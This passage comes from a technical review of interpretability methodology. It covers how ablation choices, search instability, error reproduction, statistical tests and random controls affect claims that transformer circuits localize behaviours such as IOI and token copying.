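Miller and colleagues conclude that the optimal circuit depends on the ablation as well as the prompts, because the ablation is part of the task. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation to find a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation to find one that only chooses between names.

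Others argue that some methods are better in general. Redwood Research prefers resampling because calling a component unimportant usually means that its output contains no useful information about the particular input, not that the model could run without it. Replacing the output with its value on a random input removes that information but keeps the output's usual distribution. Zero and mean ablation also remove the output's variation, so in effect they test a slightly different model. Li and Janson prefer optimal ablation because it removes the same information with the least disruption.

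These arguments are about how to remove information, whereas the X-Proportion example is about which information to remove. Researchers who use resampling still have to choose which information to remove, because values from other IOI prompts preserve the fact that a name comes next, while values from ordinary web text mostly don't. The same is true of optimal ablation. If a researcher fits a separate constant at each token position, the constants can encode the positions, and the X-Proportion edge drops out of the circuit. A single constant for all positions can't encode them, so the edge stays in.

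When Miller and colleagues summarised their work on the forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that a sufficiently clear question has a correct ablation. Miller and colleagues agreed and said this was what they had meant. Another point in the comments was that mean ablation over web text should work as well as zero ablation for including the decision to output a name in the circuit, and they conceded that their advice had been imprecise.

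A narrower disagreement remains about mean and resample ablation over the same prompts. The commenter saw both as approximations, needing less computation, to averaging the model's output over many resampled values, which would reduce the influence of any one wrong answer. That average seems a sensible target for the sports circuit, though it requires many runs and researchers would still have to choose which prompts to sample from.

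### Several circuits for one behaviour

Fixing the method and the task still doesn't guarantee a single circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each sequence contained five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and the first five tokens again, and the model had to predict the target next.

The researchers kept the copying rule fixed and varied the tokens, drawing them from four bands of training-data frequency plus a mixed control. They repeated each search three times with new prompts. This gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits, and ablating any one of them reduced accuracy on the task to 0% or almost 0%.

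The circuits looked specialised because those for rare tokens were larger in the four bigger models, and circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands. To check whether these differences reflected different computations, the researchers took the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges found in only one band. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. Random edges raised accuracy by about one point.

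The models' internal states also did not seem to depend on the band. In the four bigger models, copying the last token's residual stream from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another made the model output the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as copying within a band.

A method that finds no difference might be unable to detect one. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one opening token, the model should copy the answer from the prompt, and after another, it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of the models, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on MLP blocks. The team ran the same search on those six models.

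| | Copying, by token frequency | Two different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap (Jaccard), same condition | 0.39–0.80 | 0.79 |
| Edge overlap, different conditions | 0.37–0.76 | 0.21 |
| Share of benefit that carries over to other conditions | 81–97% | −6% |

The method therefore detects separate mechanisms when they are as distinct as these. It might miss subtler differences because it treats each edge the same way at every token position, so two circuits that use the same edge at different positions would look interchangeable.

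One sign of specialisation remained under resampling, where band-specific edges helped their own band by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than they helped other bands. This gap nearly vanished under zero ablation, and the researchers conclude that resampling produced it. For the three largest models, the zero-ablation result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because zero ablation left their accuracy near chance, leaving little benefit to compare.

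The study also tested circuits by node instead of by edge. A node-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the edges shared by all five conditions gave an accuracy of about 12% alone and about 97% when the test also kept the same components' other outgoing edges, which the search had rejected. For the IOI circuit, the node-level test lowered the score from nearly 150% to 87%. In both cases, the circuit looks more faithful under the node-level test because the test leaves more of the original network running.

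Redundancy probably explains much of the variation. When several edges can do the same job, as h1 and h2 can in the max example, small differences in the prompts may decide which one ACDC keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search is unstable and that several small circuits can work equally well, but they leave open whether the intact model uses several independent routes.

They also describe a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, separate from the one on EAP-IG scores, that found the same problem in MLPs small enough to search exhaustively. The MLPs were trained on Boolean functions, which turn true and false inputs into a true or false output. Many different circuits reproduced a network's output without error, and a single circuit could support several interpretations. Researchers who instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network could find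 several that fit. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

A faithful circuit with 3% of a model's edges is therefore good evidence that 3% can be enough, but not that the behaviour is located in those edges. Coarser claims are better supported. The previous-token and induction heads, which earlier work identified as the copying mechanism, were almost always in the part that all conditions shared. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them select.

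### Circuits that succeed where the model fails

A circuit can also score well on average over a task while failing to reproduce some of the model's behavior. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. On IOI, GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on only about 0.9% of prompts, so a circuit can miss nearly all of these mistakes with little effect on its average score. They measured how often the hand-made circuit of 26 heads chose the same name as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

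| Replacement outside the circuit | Logit difference recovered | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 64% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 91% | 100% | 10.0% |

The recovered logit difference is rescaled so that an empty circuit scores zero. Under mean ablation, the circuit gives the right answer on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. It solves the task better than the model does, so it describes the model incompletely. Under resampling, the circuit reproduces more of the model's errors, but it also fails on about 9% of the prompts that the model gets right, so some of the extra agreement on errors may come from a noisier circuit.

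Circuits from ACDC, EAP-IG and a third automated method also reproduced only 11 to 42% of the model's errors on IOI under mean ablation, even though all three methods select circuits to match the model's full output, not just its right answers. But on the docstring task, where the model errs on 35% of prompts, an EAP-IG circuit matched wrong answers about as often as right ones (69.4% and 65.6%).

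Zhang and colleagues considered two simple explanations for why circuits match a model's right answers more often than its wrong ones. One is that the prompts used in the search include too few errors. But when Gemma-2-2B answered difficult science questions, it got 38% of those prompts wrong, and a circuit with 1% of the edges still matched 80.3% of right answers and 54.4% of wrong ones. The other is that models tend to err when the margin between answers is small, so any disturbance can flip the answer. Comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins shrank several of the gaps on the science questions, but a gap remained in every IOI test.

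They then looked for the missing parts by adding attention heads at particular token positions to the hand-made IOI circuit. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors on new prompts, up from 14.2%, while agreement on prompts the model gets right fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced 17 to 41% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, by enough to lose the same 0.4 points, reproduced 20.4%.

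Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given. In a prompt that ends "gave a bone to", this information changes the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads, and the Name Movers then copy the wrong name. Replacing the object with "snack" in the input to these heads corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Holding the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs fixed removed 68 of those corrections.

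The size of the IOI circuit depends on whether the behaviour to explain is choosing the right name or making the same choices as GPT-2 small, mistakes included. The 26 heads are nearly enough to choose the right name, but matching the model's choices takes many more head positions, and even with 63 added, the circuit fails to reproduce a quarter of the errors. This is a case study of one circuit, and others may omit different things. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on right and wrong answers separately, and they regard reproducing errors as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

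## Controls that separate localization from artifact

A large Δ or a faithful circuit can result from the replacement value, from the amount of network removed, or from a search that kept whichever part scored highest. Each error has its own check. An experimenter would first write down the six choices that define the ablation and set some prompts aside, then run the checks roughly in this order:

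| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the replacement value from the question asked | Removing more or less information than the claim is about |
| 2. Repeat with a second value | Mistaking a missing offset or misleading input for lost information |
| 3. Patch in both directions | Missing parts that work only together, or that can replace one another |
| 4. Compare with random sets matched in size and type | Crediting a part with damage that any ablation of that size would do |
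| 5. Ablate the part on unrelated tasks | Mistaking a general-purpose part for a specialised one |
| 6. Plot the effect against the number of units removed | Calling a behaviour concentrated because of one cut-off |
| 7. Ablate parts jointly | Underrating parts that have backups |
| 8. Test on fresh prompts | Trusting an effect that the search selected for being large |

Detectors for unusual activations can accompany any of these checks, but none reliably catches hidden pathways that stay within the normal range.

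### Choosing and changing the replacement value

The first check is whether the replacement value suits the claim. If the claim is that a head carries the identity of a name, the replacement should be the head's output on the same sentence with another name. If the claim is that the model needs whatever information the head carries about the input, a fitted constant is better. If the task includes predicting that a name comes next, the replacement has to come from text where no name is expected.

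Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, ran an unusually thorough version of the second check. They gave Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads, a string of 200 letters, each a B or a C, followed by 50 A's, and asked it to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. Changing the string from 50 B's and 150 C's to 150 B's and 50 C's shifts the logit difference between the two words. They call this shift the count effect and looked for the heads responsible for it.

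They score a set of heads on removal and recovery:

removal = 1 − |count effect with the heads set to zero| / |count effect|

The recovery test replaces the heads' outputs with their averages from the opposite count, in both directions, and measures how closely this reproduces the count effect. A perfect score is 1 for both removal and recovery. The search adds heads one at a time until removal reaches 0.85 and recovery reaches 0.70, or until the set has 12 heads. It chose one head when all the B's came first, 12 when all the C's came first, three when the letters alternated and about seven when their order was random.

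They then kept each set fixed and tried eight combinations of replacement values, including zeros, averages, and outputs from matched or random prompts. One version took all the heads' outputs from a single random prompt, which preserves their usual combinations, and another took each head's output from a different prompt.

| Order of the letters | Lowest removal score | Lowest recovery score |
|---|---|---|
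| B's first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| C's first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The heads matter under every value tried, but no set kept its removal score above 0.85 across all the values. Because the audit kept the heads fixed, it doesn't show whether a search using another value would have chosen different heads.

### Random sets and unrelated tasks

A random control should have the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the part being tested, preferably with the same number in each layer. Li and colleagues found that random head sets matched by layer removed 2 to 7% of the count effect, while the selected sets removed 66 to 92%. They also designed two stricter controls. One draws from the 48 heads that did best when tested individually. The other picks heads from the same layer whose output vectors have a similar length, which guards against a head looking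 important only because it writes a large vector.

When random control sets are drawn from outside the circuit, as in Li and Subramani, there are too few components to choose from if the circuit takes up most of a small pool. Drawing from the whole model avoids this shortage, but some of the random sets will then include important components.

Random sets also help in reading the results on unrelated tasks, because some tasks are more fragile than others. Suppose that ablation lowers accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

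| Ablated | Drop on task T | Drop on task U |
|---|---|---|
| T's part | 20 | 30 |
| U's part | 2 | 60 |
| Random part of the same size | 1 | 28 |

Ablating the part identified for task T lowers performance on task U by only 2 points more than ablating a random part does, compared with 19 points more on T. The total drop is still larger on U because ablating a random part already lowers performance there by 28 points. Comparing different parts on the same task, as Li and Subramani do in their specificity gap, avoids most of this problem.

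### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher. The circuit fails if the data show that its share of wins is outside 40 to 60%.
- Independence: with the circuit knocked out, the model's scores should be unrelated to the intact model's scores. The test shuffles the pairing of the two sets of scores many times and checks whether the true pairing shows more dependence than the shuffled ones.
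- Minimality: every edge should matter more than an irrelevant one. To obtain irrelevant edges, they add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its new edges. An edge is unnecessary if the data show that removing it has a larger effect in fewer than 90% of such comparisons, after a correction for testing many edges.

The tests covered two compiled Tracr programs, whose true circuits are known, and four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers.

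| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both programs) | Identical scores | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass (p = 0.67) | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail (p = 0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail (p < 0.001) | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail (p = 0.01) | Unclear |

The main results list the docstring circuit as minimal, but according to an appendix it isn't, and fewer than half of its edges are significant. The IOI and greater-than circuits also failed the minimality test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI edges and 50% of the greater-than edges without making either circuit less faithful.

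Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't show a violation, so passing is easier with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real violations, and the induction data contain only 40 text sequences. The equivalence test also ignores how far the circuit's scores are from the model's. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 10 above it on half the prompts and 10 below on the rest passes. The IOI result may also depend on the ablation settings, since the same circuit outscored the model in some of Miller and colleagues' tests.

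Two more lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones. To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit should match the model more closely than at least 90% of random circuits do. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, it has to match the model more closely than at least 96 of them. The IOI and greater-than circuits did so even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges.

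A circuit passes the partial necessity test if knocking it out does more damage than knocking out a random circuit. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. On IOI and greater-than, knocking out the entire model with values from a corrupted prompt did less damage than knocking out only the circuit. For IOI, this is probably because the heads outside the circuit lower the logit difference on balance. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

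### Repeating the selection under a null

An ordinary significance test is misleading for a part that a search chose because its effect was largest. If the measured effects of 384 heads were pure noise, the largest would typically be about three standard deviations above the mean, which looks highly significant if we forget the other 383. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the entire search on data with scrambled labels:

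1. Pair each prompt that has 50 B's with its matched version that has 150.
2. For each pair, swap the labels "low count" and "high count" with probability one half.
3. Rerun every stage of the search on the swapped data, and score the resulting heads on separate prompts that are also swapped.
4. Do this 99 times and count the reruns, c, that score at least as high as the real search. Then p = (1 + c)/(99 + 1).

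No rerun matched the real score, so p was 0.01, the lowest value that 99 reruns can give. This test was possible only for the random letter order, because each of the other orders allows just one string per count.

The label-swapping null was easy to reject. Swapping labels makes the shifts from different pairs cancel, so with 96 pairs that each shift by about 3 logits, the average count effect after swapping is typically around 3/√96, or 0.3 logits. A score can't exceed the count effect in the data it comes from, so no set of heads could have come close to the real score of 2.69 logits on the swapped data. The test rules out a search that fitted noise, but a mediocre set of heads would probably have passed it too. The comparison with random sets is better evidence for these heads in particular.

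### Predictions beyond the original ablation

A useful localization should also predict results that were not used in the search. Li and colleagues kept the same heads and changed the prompts. Removal was still 0.61 to 0.84 on new pairs of counts and 0.64 to 0.93 with reworded instructions. Changing the order of the letters mattered much more. When they used eight heads chosen for one order on another, recovery ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where a negative score is worse than not patching. When they measured the effect on 256 random word pairs instead of "various" and "successful", only 6% of the 1,024 combinations of word pair and letter order met both thresholds.

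Li and colleagues' most demanding test used a task in ordinary English. The model read 16 reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other, with 77% accuracy. Ablating eight heads chosen using only the letter strings and a yes/no answer lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random sets matched by layer and 15.2 for heads chosen on the English task itself. The localization therefore predicted an effect on a task that wasn't used to choose the heads. However, the heads may help to write "yes" or "no" rather than weigh evidence, and Li and colleagues say their results can't distinguish these explanations.

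Editing is another kind of prediction. If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should show which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they traced the effect of the MLP layers and then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers. Their score for an edit is

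rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. At layer 6, the default for ROME, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

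These percentages make tracing look worse than the data justify. Rewrite scores averaged more than 96% at every layer except the last, so most of what the layer variable explains is probably the failures at the last layer, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. The finding that edits succeed almost anywhere doesn't depend on this comparison. Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing problems to bring editing closer to tracing. In one, they added noise to the subject and trained the edit to restore the true answer, as tracing does. Tracing results were then related to edit success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

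Neither result shows that the tracing was wrong. If layer 5 writes "Paris" into the residual stream and later layers read it, an edit at layer 5 or any layer in between could change the answer to "Rome". An edit can also change the answer by acting through a direction that the intact model doesn't use, as Makelov and colleagues pointed out.

Successful edits are also weak evidence for a localization. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) compared heads that researchers had linked to truthfulness with 16 randomly chosen heads. The two sets appeared very different under an existing editing method, but with the best edit the study could find for each set, the random heads steered the model's text about as well as the others. The earlier contrast came from weak edits and the choice of metric. An edit therefore needs a random control, as an ablation does, and the two should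 be optimised with equal effort.

### Where the published recommendations differ

| | Replacement value | Metric | Other advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Nanda | A matched prompt, with noise as a fallback | Logit difference; KL divergence is reasonable for circuits | Patch single layers before windows, and vary which tokens to corrupt |
| Heimersheim and Nanda | Matched prompts instead of ablation in most situations | Several, trusting logit difference most; accuracy can suit a final check | Start with coarse units, then finer ones, then single paths |
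| Li and Janson | A fitted constant | KL divergence in most of their experiments | Treat extra damage from zeros, means or resampling as spoofing |
| Miller and colleagues | Whichever fits the task, with no best choice overall | Report the spread across prompts as well as the average | Treat the ablation as part of the task's definition |

The advice on units is compatible. Patching the residual stream at one layer is coarse, but it doesn't join several layers into a window.

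The disagreement about replacement values matters more. Suppose patching a head from a matched prompt lowers the logit difference by 1.5, while replacing its output with a fitted constant lowers it by 0.1. Heimersheim and Nanda would call the head necessary for maintaining the behaviour. Li and Janson would suspect that most of the 1.5 comes from the misleading name the patch inserts, since the model does almost as well with no information from the head. Someone deciding whether to delete the head should use the 0.1, but someone studying whether it influences the intact model's choice of name should give more weight to the 1.5, after checking for hidden pathways. Miller and colleagues' advice to settle the question first therefore seems the right starting point, and the other recommendations help answer particular questions.

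### An invented claim taken through the checks

In an invented example, a model with 96 heads does task T with an average logit difference of 4.0, and −4.0 on matched prompts where the other answer is right. Setting head 9 to zero lowers the difference from 4.0 to 1.0, the largest drop for any head, and a researcher concludes that "head 9 does task T".

| Check | Invented result | Effect on the claim |
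|---|---|---|
| 1. Value from the question: patch from the matched prompt | 4.0 falls to 2.4 | Head 9 carries information about the answer, but accounts for only 20% of the gap of 8.0 |
| 2. Second value: mean ablation | 4.0 falls to 3.2 | Of the original fall of 3.0, about 2.2 came from removing a constant offset |
| 3. Other direction: clean value in the corrupted run | −4.0 rises to −0.8 | Denoising recovers 40% of the gap, twice the noising effect, which suggests redundancy |
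| 4. Random control: the 11 other heads in its layer | Average fall 0.1, largest 0.3 | The fall of 0.8 is more than a typical head would cause |
| 5. Three unrelated tasks | Falls of 0.0, 0.1 and 0.7 | Head 9 also serves the third task |
| 6. Top 1, 2, 4 and 10 heads removed | Falls of 0.8, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.5 | The ten strongest heads account for less than half of the 4.0 |
| 7. Every other head again, with head 9 already off | Head 14's effect rises from 0.1 to 1.2 | Head 14 is a backup, and the two heads together account for 2.0 |
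| 8. Fresh prompts | Head 9 alone 0.6, both heads 1.8; with new sentence templates, 0.1 and 0.3 | The search slightly inflated the effect, which mostly disappears on other templates |

The fourth check alone could not have distinguished localization from artifact, because the researcher picked head 9 for having the largest effect, and some head had to rank first. The sixth check would have missed head 14, which ranked far below the top ten until head 9 was turned off.

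The controls support only the claim that, on prompts built from the original templates, heads 9 and 14 together account for 1.8 of the 4.0 logits, head 14 partly replaces head 9 when head 9 is removed, and head 9 also contributes to another task. The researcher has not yet found the parts responsible for the other 2.2 logits.
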